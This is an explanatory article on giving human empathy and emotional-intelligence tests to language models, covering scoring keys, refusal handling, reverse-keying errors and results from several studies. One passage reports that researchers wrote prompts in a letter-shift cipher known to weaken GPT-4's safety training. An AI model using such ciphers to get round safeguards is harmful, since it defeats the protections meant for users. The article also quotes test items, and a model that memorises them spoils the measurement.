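# Giving human empathy and emotional intelligence tests to language models

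## What the tests ask and what they assume about the test-taker

Psychologists measure empathy and emotional intelligence with standardised tests, giving every taker the same questions and scoring the answers by the same rules. Since 2023, researchers have given these tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The model receives the questions and answers them in text, and the researchers score its answers as if a person had written them. Models usually score above the human average on tests with better and worse answers. On questionnaires in which takers describe themselves, their scores range from the bottom of the scale to near human levels.

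Some studies look similar but have another purpose. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, point out that a model can also be used to assess people, or to play a person with a given age and personality. These uses need different standards of evidence. If a researcher tells a model to answer as a kind nurse, a high empathy score shows how well the model plays that role.

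### Empathy and emotional intelligence

Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels. Affective empathy is feeling something in response to that person's feelings, such as compassion for a grieving friend. Either can occur without the other. For example, someone may recognize a colleague's fear and remain unmoved, or tear up when a stranger cries without knowing the cause.

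Psychologists disagree about how to distinguish empathy from sympathy and from distress caught from another person. In *The Toronto Empathy Questionnaire*, Spreng, McKinnon and colleagues (2009) gave 200 students 142 statements, most of them from existing questionnaires, and ran a factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to answer alike. By a lenient rule of thumb, the analysis produced 41 groups. Two tests with "empathy" in the title may therefore measure rather different things, and an "empathy score" means little unless the tester names the test and the subscale.

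Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, define emotional intelligence as how well someone reasons about emotions, which is the sense that matters for most model studies. They note that the term is also used more loosely for traits such as optimism and motivation. Ability emotional intelligence is skill at recognising, understanding and managing emotions. Some researchers call this cognitive empathy, according to Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*. Results from a test of this skill can therefore support headlines about machine empathy in the cognitive sense at most.

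### Self-report questionnaires and ability tests

A self-report questionnaire is a list of statements about the test-taker. The Toronto Empathy Questionnaire (TEQ) has 16, including "I have tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me". The test-taker rates how often each applies, from never (0) to always (4), so totals range from 0 to 64. Half the statements describe a lack of empathy, such as "I become irritated when someone cries", so the scorer reverses those ratings before adding them up.

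The Interpersonal Reactivity Index (IRI) has 28 statements in four subscales of seven. Perspective taking covers seeing things from another's side, fantasy covers absorption in fictional characters, empathic concern covers sympathy and compassion, and personal distress covers the test-taker's own unease. *Using Fiction to Assess Mental State Understanding* gives "Being in a tense, emotional situation scares me" as an example of a personal distress item. Adding all four subscales into one score is a bad idea, because factor studies suggest that personal distress may not be a core part of empathy. Among the students Spreng and colleagues tested, those with higher personal distress also reported more of the social and communication difficulties associated with autism (a correlation of .36).

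Ability tests give the test-taker problems to solve. In one item of the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU), an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses what Alfonso most likely feels from joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. The companion Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM) describes someone in a bad situation, and the test-taker chooses which of four actions would help most. Other ability tests use longer stories or require the test-taker to identify two emotions at once. In the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale (LEAS), test-takers describe feelings in their own written words, and raters score how finely the descriptions distinguish emotions. In Reading the Mind in the Eyes, the test-taker sees 36 photographs of actors' eye regions and chooses which of four mental states each one expresses.

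In *The Measurement of Emotional Intelligence*, O'Connor, Hill and colleagues (2019) distinguish questionnaires, which measure typical behaviour, from ability tests, which measure best performance. People filling in a questionnaire report what they usually do and feel, and can exaggerate to look good. On an ability test they have to find the best answer they can, so they cannot fake knowledge they lack. But people who know the best response do not reliably give it in life, and ability scores predict everyday behaviour less well than questionnaire scores do. Likewise, a model's multiple-choice score does not establish how the model will treat an upset user.

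Self-report measures empathy imperfectly even in people. *Measures of empathy and compassion*, a scoping review, cites a meta-analysis of 85 studies in which self-reported cognitive empathy explained only about 1% of the variation in scores on behavioural tests of it. Questionnaire scores can still reflect how empathic a person seems to others. In *Are You Really Empathic?* (Hasan, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), 18 people held conversations about personal experiences, and speakers saw more care and compassion in listeners with higher TEQ scores.

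### Where a human score gets its meaning

Turning a set of questions into a test takes extensive work with people. For the MSCEIT 2, the 2025 revision of a commercial ability test, Mayer and colleagues first divided the construct, the unobserved quality a test is meant to measure, into four areas: perceiving emotions, connecting them to sensations and other experiences, understanding them and managing them. They reviewed the research on each area and wrote items to match. They watched 43 adults take a draft and interviewed them afterwards. A panel of eight psychologists decided the answers to 159 items, and a pilot with 523 people showed which items did not fit with the rest.

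The team then chose a norm sample of 3,000 people to match census figures for the United States and Canada. Test-takers' scores are compared with this group's. Before drawing the sample, the team excluded people who had finished in under 12 minutes, failed an attention check, skipped a tenth of the questions or given one response more than half the time. They also cut seven items for fairness after comparing the answers of men and women and of four racial and ethnic groups. The final test has 83 scored items.

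Scores from such a test deserve trust only if the test is reliable and valid. Reliability is consistency, and validity is whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that high reliability is necessary for high validity but does not guarantee it. A model could give the same 16 ratings each time it takes the whole test in a fresh conversation, and the total might still be unrelated to empathy.

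The usual index of reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the items hang together. For a test of k items,

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores).

Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, approaches 1 when people who score high on one item tend to score high on the others. Alpha was .85 for the TEQ in its first sample and .88 for the whole MSCEIT 2, but only .56 for the part on connecting emotions. The variances in the formula measure differences between people. If a researcher runs one model fifty times and puts the scores into the same formula, the result describes random variation between runs instead.

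Retesting checks consistency over time. When 65 of the Toronto students took the TEQ again after about 66 days, their two sets of scores correlated at .81. *Empathy in Hippocampal Amnesia* reports correlations of .61 to .81 for the IRI subscales over a similar interval.

No single number establishes a test's validity, so researchers check that the test correlates more strongly with measures of the same quality than with measures of other things. Scores on the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire (TEQ), for example, correlated at .74 with the empathic concern scale of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index (IRI) and at .35 with Reading the Mind in the Eyes. Some critics cited by O'Connor and colleagues argue that emotional intelligence, as ability tests measure it, is just general intelligence. Mayer and colleagues reply that it is one of several broad intelligences, distinct from verbal or mathematical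 ability even though it correlates with them at around .60. This dispute matters for language models because a system that is very good at reading and reasoning might do well on these tests without any skill specific to emotions.

The MSCEIT 2 sets the norm sample's average at 100 with a standard deviation of 15, so a person who scores 130 is two standard deviations above average. The uncertainty around a score of 130 is about 15 points either way, compared with about 9 for a score of 85. The test therefore distinguishes between low scorers better than between high scorers, which is a problem when testing language models because they often score high.

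*Position* (2025), a paper arguing that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests, describes the tests as "population-calibrated measurement instruments". Their items, scoring and interpretation are based on data from a defined group of people, and the tests may not be valid outside that group. Mayer and colleagues advise caution about applying their test beyond wealthy Western countries. A language model differs from the norm sample much more than people in other countries do. A tester would have to demonstrate measurement invariance, meaning that test-takers with the same level of a construct answer alike whatever group they belong to.

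### Who decides which answer is right

Unlike arithmetic problems, most emotional problems have no correct answer independent of people's opinions, so test makers have to build an answer key. They have done this in three ways.

The first scoring key was consensus, which scores answers by how a sample of people responded. *QEPro*, a paper on a French test for managers, describes a version in which the most common answer counts as correct. Another version gives credit in proportion to the share of people who chose the same option. Mayer and colleagues originally defended general consensus by arguing that emotional expression and language had evolved, so common understanding should carry real information. Critics answered that a consensus key might miss people who understand emotions better than most. A further worry with language models is that training on human writing teaches them to produce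 what people typically write, so they may easily reach high agreement with typical answers.

Experts can set the scoring key instead, as they did for the STEM. The original MSCEIT combined this with proportional credit, so an option chosen by 81% of the experts earned 0.81 of a point. For the MSCEIT 2, the experts worked from research manuals of 12 to 22 pages per area, debated their disagreements and removed items on which they could not find a clear answer. This is more careful than just polling specialists, but the key still depends on a panel's judgement.

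A theory can also supply the correct answers. The STEU uses appraisal theory, which holds that emotions follow from how a person evaluates an event. *Psychometric Properties and Criterion Validity of STEU-B and STEM-B in Chinese Context* lists seven dimensions, including whether the event suits the person's motives, what caused it and how certain it is. Combinations of these yield 17 emotions. In Alfonso's case, something unpleasant has definitely ended, so under the theory he feels relief. Mayer and colleagues object that no one theory is accepted by everyone and that even good theories fit the data imperfectly, so some sensible answers will be scored as wrong.

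The Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo), a workplace test, uses an answer key based on theory. Its emotion management part has 20 items, each with five options that represent five styles of handling conflict, from accommodation to competing. Each style is correct in exactly four items, so a test-taker that always picks the most accommodating option, as one might expect of an agreeable chatbot, would score 20%. A key based on the most popular answers might not penalize that strategy.

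### What the tests take for granted

Test makers write for human takers and leave a good deal unsaid about them.

- The taker is one lasting person. A retest after two months makes sense only if the same individual comes back with much the same disposition. Hasan and colleagues gave the TEQ to each listener only once because they regarded the trait as stable by definition. With a chatbot, a new version or a different set of background instructions can change the answers overnight.
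- The taker remembers past behaviour. The TEQ's instructions ask how frequently the taker feels or acts in a certain way, and "often" is a summary of many occasions. A model in a fresh conversation normally has no record of its earlier ones to summarise.
- The taker has feelings to report, and a life in which they arise. The items mention friends with problems, people crying and someone close who is happy.
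- The taker has not seen the items before. The publisher of the MSCEIT 2 withholds its data for reasons of test security. The TEQ, by contrast, stands in full at the end of the article that introduced it, and complete item lists for the STEU and STEM are online, where anyone assembling training data can collect them.

Ability tests depend much less on the first three of these. Whether Alfonso feels relief does not depend on the taker's memories or feelings. GECo items are partly an exception because they put the taker in the scene and ask "What do you do?", but the best choice earns the marks whether or not the taker would really make it. Having seen the items before distorts ability test scores the most, because a remembered answer earns full marks.

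### How a language model produces an answer

A language model answers by continuing a text. Its developers first train it on a vast body of documents to predict what comes next. In a later phase, called post-training, they train it on conversations so that the replies of a character called the Assistant become more helpful and accurate and less harmful. When a tester enters a questionnaire item, the system assigns probabilities to possible continuations and samples from them, so two runs can produce different ratings. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah, researchers at Claude's maker Anthropic, argue that the reply is best understood as the Assistant's line in a story. The model draws on the people and fictional characters in its training text to produce this character, and post-training refines it. They say this explains why Claude has written of "our ancestors"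 and "our bodies", and why models express joy or distress that no one deliberately trained into them. They are unsure how complete the account is. Either way, training shaped how the model describes itself, so it takes further argument to treat a rating of "often" on the TEQ as evidence of anything beyond that self-description.

### Which instrument for which claim

The last column below gives roughly the strongest conclusion that a model's high score could support, assuming the model had not seen the items before and would still score high if they were reworded.

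| Instrument | What the taker does | Where the score comes from | Claim it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEQ | Rates 16 statements by frequency | Sum of self-ratings, 0–64 | The model describes itself as emotionally responsive to others |
| IRI | Rates 28 statements by how well they fit | Four separate sums, 0–28 each | The model describes itself as high on that one subscale |
| STEU | Picks the likely emotion, or its cause, in 42 short situations | Appraisal theory | The model infers emotions as one theory predicts them |
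| STEM | Picks the most effective action in 44 short situations | Experts | The model picks actions that experts consider effective |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (Blends) | Picks a pair of emotions for each of 20 longer stories | Theory and data on emotional cues | The model identifies mixed emotions from written cues |
| GECo, regulation and management parts | Picks thoughts or actions in 48 workplace scenes | Theories of coping and of conflict | The model knows which responses suit which situation |
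| MSCEIT 2 | Solves 83 problems with text, pictures and video | Expert panel working from research | The model reasons well about emotions across several areas |
| LEAS | Writes how people in a scene would feel | Raters | The model writes finely distinguished descriptions of feelings |
| Reading the Mind in the Eyes | Picks a mental state for each of 36 photographs | Fixed answer key | The model matches mental-state words to images of eyes |

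## Giving a self-report empathy questionnaire

The TEQ and the IRI have produced erratic results with language models, even though they look like the easiest tests to give, since the tester only pastes in some statements and adds up the ratings. In 2023 one team found that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored far below people on empathic concern. Another team, using a short scale derived from the IRI, found that it scored well above them. A year later a third team gave the TEQ to newer models and reported totals close to zero. Much of this variation probably comes from how the testers worded the prompt, treated refusals and added up the ratings.

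### Asking the questions

A tester can show the model the whole questionnaire or one statement at a time. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Who is ChatGPT?*, put all of a scale's statements into one prompt, shuffled their order and repeated this ten times per model. This takes only one request per run and resembles giving a person the full questionnaire. But the model's earlier ratings stay in its context, and it may keep later ones in line with them, which would make the items look more consistent with each other than if each were rated separately. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, avoided this by sending each statement in its own request with the instructions and response scale, which for the IRI means 28 requests per run.

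Both methods need more than one run. In the 2026 study, three statements happened to appear twice with identical prompts, and the models gave the same number both times in only 70.5% of the usable pairs. That study used the default temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how random the choice of words is). Huang and colleagues set it to zero or nearly zero, so most of the variation between their ten runs presumably came from the shuffling.

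The tester must also decide what counts as an answer. Huang and colleagues told each model that it was a helpful assistant who could reply only with numbers. They did this partly to simplify scoring and partly because models often declined to discuss personal opinions and experiences. In *Exploring ChatGPT's Empathic Abilities*, Schaaff, Reinig and Schlippe (2023) entered the questions unchanged and got free text back. Three annotators then decided which option on the questionnaire each reply matched. They used the majority's choice, and if all three disagreed, they discussed it.

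Schaaff and colleagues also tried to automate the matching with Sentence-BERT, a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers, with similar lists for sentences that have similar meanings. It matched each reply to the closest option and was right for 70 of 182 replies (38.5%), compared with the 20% to 25% expected from guessing among four or five options. A tester today could use another language model instead, but should still compare a sample of its decisions with those of human annotators.

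Free-text answers preserve the model's wording, including any objection to the question, but someone has to convert an answer such as "I don't have feelings, but I can offer support" into a point on a scale. On an empathy questionnaire, that one judgement can determine a large part of the score. Schaaff and colleagues report annotator agreement for a separate emotion-labelling task, but not for the questionnaires.

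### When the model says it has no feelings

The simplest defensible way to score such a denial, whether or not it is true, is to count it as missing. Plisiecki and colleagues did this and lost 5,113 of 72,150 answers (7%) across all their questionnaires when the prompt left open who was answering. When they asked the same models to answer as a typical human, they lost 2,264 (3%). Under the open prompt, 41 of the 50 models gave a usable rating to all 28 IRI statements.

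To get more answers, they also tried a third prompt, which asked the model to rate its "functional analog" of whatever the statement described and told it that a hedged best estimate was more useful than a refusal. This cut the missing answers to 2,414, but it also changed the question. A follow-up study, *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026), compared the open prompt with the functional one on two scales of its own. The models' scores under the two prompts correlated at only .60 on one scale and .43 on the other, so the models ranked in a noticeably different order under the functional prompt. A tester who uses the functional prompt only for the models that refuse will be mixing two measurements.

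Leaving out models that refuse a lot can also bias the average. For the main part of the follow-up, the team gave 48 scored statements to 206 models with downloadable weights and required at least 18 valid answers out of 24 on each scale. Most of the 23 models that fell short had refused often. These models would presumably have denied having feelings the most, so the average of the remaining 183 may overstate how readily models in general claim feelings. The team recorded refusals separately for each model, which is good practice because a score from 12 answers out of 16 means little unless the reader knows what happened to the other four.

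Restricting a model's output to the numbers on the scale makes refusal impossible. Some of the 206 models were base models, which have had no post-training and do not reliably follow a chat format. In a pilot on one of them, the researchers got about 5% usable answers with the chat format and about 50% with plain text continuation. When they restricted its output to the scale's numbers, they got 100%. A perfect response rate obtained this way does not show whether the model would have objected.

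### Reversing the right statements

Questionnaires include statements that describe a lack of empathy, partly to detect test takers who agree with everything. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) paraphrases one from the IRI's perspective taking scale as "I sometimes find it difficult to see another person's point of view." The tester reverses the rating for such a statement by subtracting it from the sum of the lowest and highest options, which is 4 on a 0–4 scale and 8 on a 1–7 scale. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) reverses ratings this way on a 1–7 altruism questionnaire for 24 models.

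Some researchers number the IRI's response options from 0 to 4 and others from 1 to 5, so raw scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. Participants in *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026) averaged 3.70 for empathic concern on the 1–5 version. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by the seven items gives 18.9 on the usual range of 0 to 28. Without the subtraction, the result is 25.9, which makes their empathic concern look exceptionally high.

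A test taker who gives every statement the lowest rating still scores above zero, because the lowest rating on a reverse-keyed statement earns 4 points. Three of the seven empathic concern statements are reverse-keyed, so this test taker scores 3 × 4 = 12 on that subscale. Each of the other three subscales has two reverse-keyed statements, which gives a score of 8.

### GPT-3.5 in free text

Schaaff and colleagues gave ChatGPT five questionnaires: the IRI, the TEQ, the Empathy Quotient, the Perth Empathy Scale and the Autism Spectrum Quotient. The Perth Empathy Scale covers positive and negative emotions separately. On the Autism Spectrum Quotient, a higher score means more autistic traits.

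| Questionnaire | Range | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRI fantasy | 0–28 | 17 | 15.7 | 18.8 |
| IRI perspective taking | 0–28 | 16 | 16.8 | 18.0 |
| IRI empathic concern | 0–28 | 11 | 19.0 | 21.7 |
| IRI personal distress | 0–28 | 9 | 9.5 | 12.3 |
| Empathy Quotient | 0–80 | 34 | 41.8 | 47.2 |
| TEQ | 0–64 | 41 | 43.6 | 48.3 |
| Perth Empathy Scale | 0–100 | 40 | 64.1 | 66.9 |
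| Autism Spectrum Quotient | 0–50 | 19 | 17.8 | 15.4 |

They concluded that ChatGPT was less empathic than the average healthy person. Its empathic concern score was the most striking, about two standard deviations below the men's average and nearly three below the women's. But if the model had denied every statement and the annotators had recorded each denial as the lowest rating, it would have scored 12 for empathic concern and 8 for personal distress, the two subscales that ask most directly about feelings. Its actual empathic concern score was within one point of 12, and its personal distress score was 9. The totals alone cannot prove that this happened, but it explains them at least as well as the chatbot having little compassion.

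Some of the other gaps are smaller than they sound. Schaaff and colleagues report a significant difference between ChatGPT and men on perspective taking, but it is only 0.78 of a point, a sixth of a standard deviation. Their comparison group included 579 men, enough to make even a gap this small statistically significant. The test also treats ChatGPT's score as exact, though another run could easily have changed it by a point. Their table also puts ChatGPT's empathic concern 73% below the men's average, but the correct figure is 42%, because 73% is how far the men's average is above ChatGPT's.

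The same study also tested how ChatGPT handled emotion in writing. ChatGPT rewrote ten neutral sentences to express six emotions each, and human labellers recognised the intended emotion in 55 of the 60 results. It also answered about 20,000 emotional messages. An automatic classifier judged that 70.7% of the replies expressed the same emotion as the message, although it labelled more than half of the replies to angry messages joyful. Cheerfulness towards an angry person may be tactless or soothing, and the labels don't distinguish the two. Still, a model that denied concern on a questionnaire could evidently write text that fitted other people's emotions.

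### The comparison with autistic people

Schaaff and colleagues add that ChatGPT's scores were better than those of people diagnosed with Asperger syndrome or high-functioning autism. On the Empathy Quotient, ChatGPT scored 34, while more than 80% of the diagnosed people in an earlier study scored below 30. On the Autism Spectrum Quotient, ChatGPT scored 19, while diagnosed people averaged 35.8.

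Neither figure can support the claim. The cut-off of 30 is useful because it separates two groups of people, and a chatbot belongs to neither. The Autism Spectrum Quotient covers social skills, communication, imagination, attention to detail and the ability to switch attention. Someone who likes routine and notices small details scores higher on it without being any less kind, so a low score does not measure empathy.

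The comparison also conflicts with research the team cites. Several studies have found that autistic people may have trouble working out what others think but still feel concern and compassion. ChatGPT's answers showed the opposite pattern, with scores close to average on perspective taking and lowest, relative to people, on concern. Ranking the two on a single scale from less to more empathic hides that difference and treats autistic people as a benchmark for lack of empathy.

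### High scores when only numbers are allowed

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 in the same year and got very different results. Their collection of 13 questionnaires, PsychoBench, includes a ten-item empathy scale shortened from the IRI. It also includes two emotional intelligence questionnaires, the Emotional Intelligence Scale (EIS) and the Wong and Law Emotional Intelligence Scale (WLEIS).

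| Scale | Range | Llama 2 13B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 1–7 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| EIS | 33–165 | 128.6 | 132.9 | 151.4 | 124.8 (men), 130.9 (women) |
| WLEIS, own emotions | 1–7 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| WLEIS, others' emotions | 1–7 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| WLEIS, using emotion | 1–7 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| WLEIS, regulating emotion | 1–7 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

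GPT-3.5 scored 6.2 on the empathy scale, which is 87% of the way up, and people scored 4.9, which is 65%. In the study by Schaaff and colleagues, GPT-3.5 reached 39% of the maximum on empathic concern, and people reached 68% to 77%. The statements were not identical, and the two teams may have used different releases of the model. The clearest difference is that one team allowed the model to say it had no feelings, while the other told it to reply only with numbers.

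Huang and colleagues conclude that language models have notably higher emotional intelligence than the average human. They classify the EIS and the WLEIS as ability tests, although both are questionnaires in which respondents rate themselves. GPT-4 rated its knowledge of its own emotions at 6.2, higher than 418 Hong Kong undergraduates rated theirs. It solved no problems that would support this rating, and a tendency to give flattering answers would produce the same score.

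It is also unclear whether a truthful high rating would predict much. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) found no relationship between how empathic people said they were and how empathically they wrote, as rated by language models. In the small conversation study by Hasan and colleagues, however, TEQ scores did match what speakers saw. The two studies used different questionnaires and judges, so the link between self-reported and observed empathy in people remains uncertain.

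In PsychoBench, Huang and colleagues also tried to bypass GPT-4's trained answers by writing the prompts in a cipher that shifts each letter three places, which earlier work had shown to weaken the model's safety training. GPT-4's empathy score dropped from 6.8 to 4.6, slightly below the human average. They hoped the cipher would reveal the model's "true thoughts", but it may just have made the statements harder to read and pushed the ratings towards the middle of the scale.

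### Eleven models near the bottom of the TEQ

Williams and Rosman (2025) reported the lowest scores. They tested eleven models between June and November 2024, ranging from TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used a fresh chat for each test. Three of the tests had better and worse answers: short stories about white lies, double bluffs and misunderstandings; the STEU; and, for models that could process pictures, images of eyes. The large models did very well on these. GPT-4o outscored even people with psychology training on the STEU. On the images, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o were strong on anger, disgust, happiness, sadness and surprise, but people were better at recognising fear.

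The eleven models then took the TEQ and scored between 0 and 14, compared with about 45 for students. Williams and Rosman read this as low affective empathy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, repeats the finding as "weaker affective empathy" and combines it with other work to suggest, tentatively, that models are better at understanding feelings than at sharing them. That contrast would be weak even if the TEQ scores were sound, because it compares problems the models solved with descriptions they gave of themselves. The arithmetic also suggests that the scores may not be sound.

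Call the sum of the raw ratings on the eight warm statements W, and the sum on the eight cold ones C. Each lies between 0 and 32, and the correct score is

TEQ = W + (32 − C).

| Answers | Correct score | Score without reversing |
|---|---|---|
| "Never" to all 16 statements | 32 | 0 |
| "Always" to all 16 statements | 32 | 64 |
| "Always" to the warm ones, "never" to the cold ones | 64 | 32 |
| "Never" to the warm ones, "always" to the cold ones | 0 | 32 |
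| Warm ratings that add up to 14, "never" to the cold ones | 46 | 14 |

A model with no feelings that answered "never" to every item would therefore score 32, as would a model that gave every item any other single rating. Random ratings would also average 32, with a standard deviation of about 5.7, so confusion in the smaller models does not explain scores of 14 and below.

To get a genuine 0, a model has to answer that it never has tender feelings for the less fortunate and always becomes irritated when someone cries. A genuine 14 requires C to exceed W by 18 points, which means rating the cold statements, on average, more than two steps higher than the warm ones. Such answers would describe a callous person, and it is hard to believe that eleven chatbots from different developers all gave them.

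Two scoring mistakes could produce such totals. If the tester forgets to reverse the ratings of the cold statements, a model that answers "never" to every statement scores 0, and one that rates the warm statements modestly and rejects all the cold ones scores 14 instead of 46, which is about what the students scored. Or the tester may enter each refusal as zero points after reversing, so that a model that declines every statement scores 0 and one that answers a handful scores a little more. Williams and Rosman describe the TEQ score as the sum of the ratings across all items. They say they followed each test's established scoring rules and refer to a supplement for the details, but they don't mention reversal or refusals on the TEQ in their methods section. The ratings for each statement would show whether either mistake occurred. Without them, the 0 to 14 range is not good evidence that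 models lack affective empathy.

This also bears on why GPT-3.5 scored 41 and GPT-4o, a later and stronger model, only 14. At face value, GPT-3.5 rated the warm statements 9 points above the cold ones, while GPT-4o rated the cold ones 18 points higher. A real difference between the models is possible, since the 2026 study by Plisiecki and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro, both from one developer, differed widely in how they answered questionnaires generally. But a difference in scoring or in the handling of refusals is more likely, because it would be odd for GPT-4o to describe itself as callous when GPT-4 had rated itself 6.8 out of 7 for empathy. The two teams also collected answers differently. Schaaff's annotators interpreted free text, whereas Williams and Rosman asked the models to select responses as if evaluating their own emotional experiences.

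*Can Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive and Affective Empathy as Humans?* also reports that GPT-4 scored below people on the IRI and a second questionnaire. The low TEQ score is the most extreme of these results and fits least well with how the TEQ works.

### Newer models

In 2026, Plisiecki and colleagues gave 45 questionnaires, including the IRI, to 50 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did not publish ordinary subscale totals, so we cannot tell from the study whether these models rate themselves higher or lower than people do. Instead, they analyzed how the models' answers differed and found that a single dimension accounted for 47% of the differences between models across all the questionnaires. A score built from the IRI answers correlated with this dimension at .946. The researchers interpret the dimension partly as how readily a model describes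 itself as having experiences, and partly as a preference for socially desirable answers.

One IRI statement, for example, is about imagining how you would feel if the events of a novel were happening to you. The variance of the models' ratings for it was about 14 times as large under the open prompt as when they simulated a typical human. The models largely agreed on how a typical human would rate the statement, but disagreed on whether it could apply to the respondent.

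The follow-up study suggests that post-training shapes these answers. In 62 of 67 pairs, the post-trained model agreed more with statements about warmth, absorption and meaning than its base model did, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger post-trained models also tended to reject statements about distress and loss of control more than smaller ones did, while size made almost no difference among base models. The researchers noticed this second pattern only during the analysis and say it needs confirming on new models.

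If both patterns carry over to the IRI, a large current assistant should score high on empathic concern and low on personal distress, which a single IRI total would not show.

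## Giving a multiple-choice emotional intelligence test

The tester scores a multiple-choice test against an answer key, so they don't have to decide how to interpret a model's denial that it has feelings. Schlegel and colleagues gave five such tests to six models, which averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for people. They then had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests and gave these to human volunteers.

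### The five tests

The psychologists Carolyn MacCann and Richard Roberts published the STEM and the STEU in 2008. Austin (2010) points out in *Measurement of ability emotional intelligence* that researchers can get the answer keys to both tests for free, unlike the MSCEIT's.

MacCann and Roberts took the STEM's situations from interviews with 50 people. Another 99 people wrote possible responses, and the researchers kept four per situation. According to *New Approaches to Measuring Emotional Intelligence* (MacCann, 2006), two panels of experts, one of 12 and one of 6, judged the options. The experts were emotion researchers, psychologists, therapists and life coaches. In one item, Surbhi starts a job where no one is particularly friendly. Ten of the twelve experts said he should make an effort to talk to people, and two said he should concentrate on his work.

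The STEU covers 14 emotions with three items each: one abstract, one from private life and one from work. The abstract item for relief describes an unwanted situation that becomes less likely or stops. In the work item, Alfonso's unpleasant supervisor leaves, and in the private-life item, an irritating neighbour moves away. All three items offer the same five emotions as answers. A model given the whole test in one prompt therefore receives the general rule together with two applications of it, as does a person taking the test on paper.

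Schlegel helped to develop the other three tests. In the Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (GEMOK-Blends), each story is 100–140 words long and contains five kinds of cue: how the character judges the situation, how they feel, what they want to do, how they outwardly express the emotion and how their body changes. In one story, Rachel is at her favourite band's concert. She feels like dancing, laughs with her friends, and closes her eyes as her heart beats faster. The test-taker chooses among pairs of emotions such as "joy and pride" and "pleasure and interest". The answer key is based on theory and research on which cues go with which emotions.

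The regulation part of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo) has 28 workplace scenes, and the test-taker chooses two of four possible thoughts for each. In one scene, you have finished a big project, and your boss complains that you neglected your other projects. You can accept that bosses are never fully satisfied, remember the client's praise, blame yourself for poor organisation, or decide that the boss is always unfair. According to the research behind the answer key, the first two are helpful ways of coping. Choosing both earns one point, choosing one earns half a point, and choosing neither earns nothing.

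The management part covers how to handle other people's emotions. For example, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your meeting, and the options range from cancelling the meeting to telling him it is too important to miss. The answer key is based on a theory of when each style of response is appropriate, so the right answer depends on details such as how much time there is.

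### From cue to keyed answer

The STEU's answer key follows Ira Roseman's appraisal theory. *Appraisals of Emotion-Eliciting Events* (Roseman, Spindel and Jose, 1990) sets out an earlier version of it. In one item, an irritating neighbour of Eve's moves to another state, and the options are regret, hope, relief, sadness and joy. Eve would judge that the move suits her, has definitely happened and removes something she wanted to avoid, so the keyed answer is relief.

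| Option | When the theory predicts it | Eve's case |
|---|---|---|
| Relief | Something unwanted has definitely gone or stayed away | Fits |
| Joy | Something wanted has definitely arrived | She has escaped a nuisance, not gained a reward |
| Hope | A good outcome is possible but uncertain | The neighbour has already moved |
| Sadness | Something wanted is definitely missing | She has lost nothing she wanted |
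| Regret | The person caused a bad outcome | The outcome is good, and she did not cause it |

A test-taker can choose "relief" without knowing any of this, because people often write about relief when a nuisance ends. That answer gets the same score as one based on the knowledge.

### Six models, ten runs each

In December 2024 and January 2025, Schlegel and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. They pasted in each test's original instructions and as many items as would fit in the chat window (10,000 characters for Copilot), then sent the rest in further prompts. Each model took each test ten times, in a new conversation each time, for a total of 300 runs. The team had preregistered only one run per test with ChatGPT-4, and added the other models and the repeats later.

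Sending items in batches is convenient but may affect the score. *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents* describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5's performance on STEU items depended on whether it received them alone, together with the questions it had already answered, or after being asked to appraise the situation.

The table shows the average percentage of correct answers. The human scores come from the tests' original validation studies, and the last column shows the score expected from random guessing.

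| Test | People | ChatGPT-4 | ChatGPT-o1 | Copilot | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 52 | 75 | 83 | 79 | 75 | 76 | 80 | 25 |
| STEU | 60 | 72 | 85 | 78 | 77 | 77 | 81 | 20 |
| GEMOK-Blends | 67 | 80 | 87 | 85 | 87 | 83 | 90 | 20 |
| GECo regulation | 56 | 87 | 89 | 92 | 89 | 78 | 82 | 50 |
| GECo management | 45 | 82 | 74 | 75 | 68 | 67 | 85 | 20 |
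| Average | 56 | 79 | 84 | 82 | 79 | 76 | 84 | 27 |

Every model beat the human average on every test. The University of Geneva's press release *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?* gives the models' overall average as 82%. The models were also fairly consistent. The standard deviation over ten runs was never more than 7 percentage points, and DeepSeek's scores on GEMOK-Blends and GECo management hardly varied.

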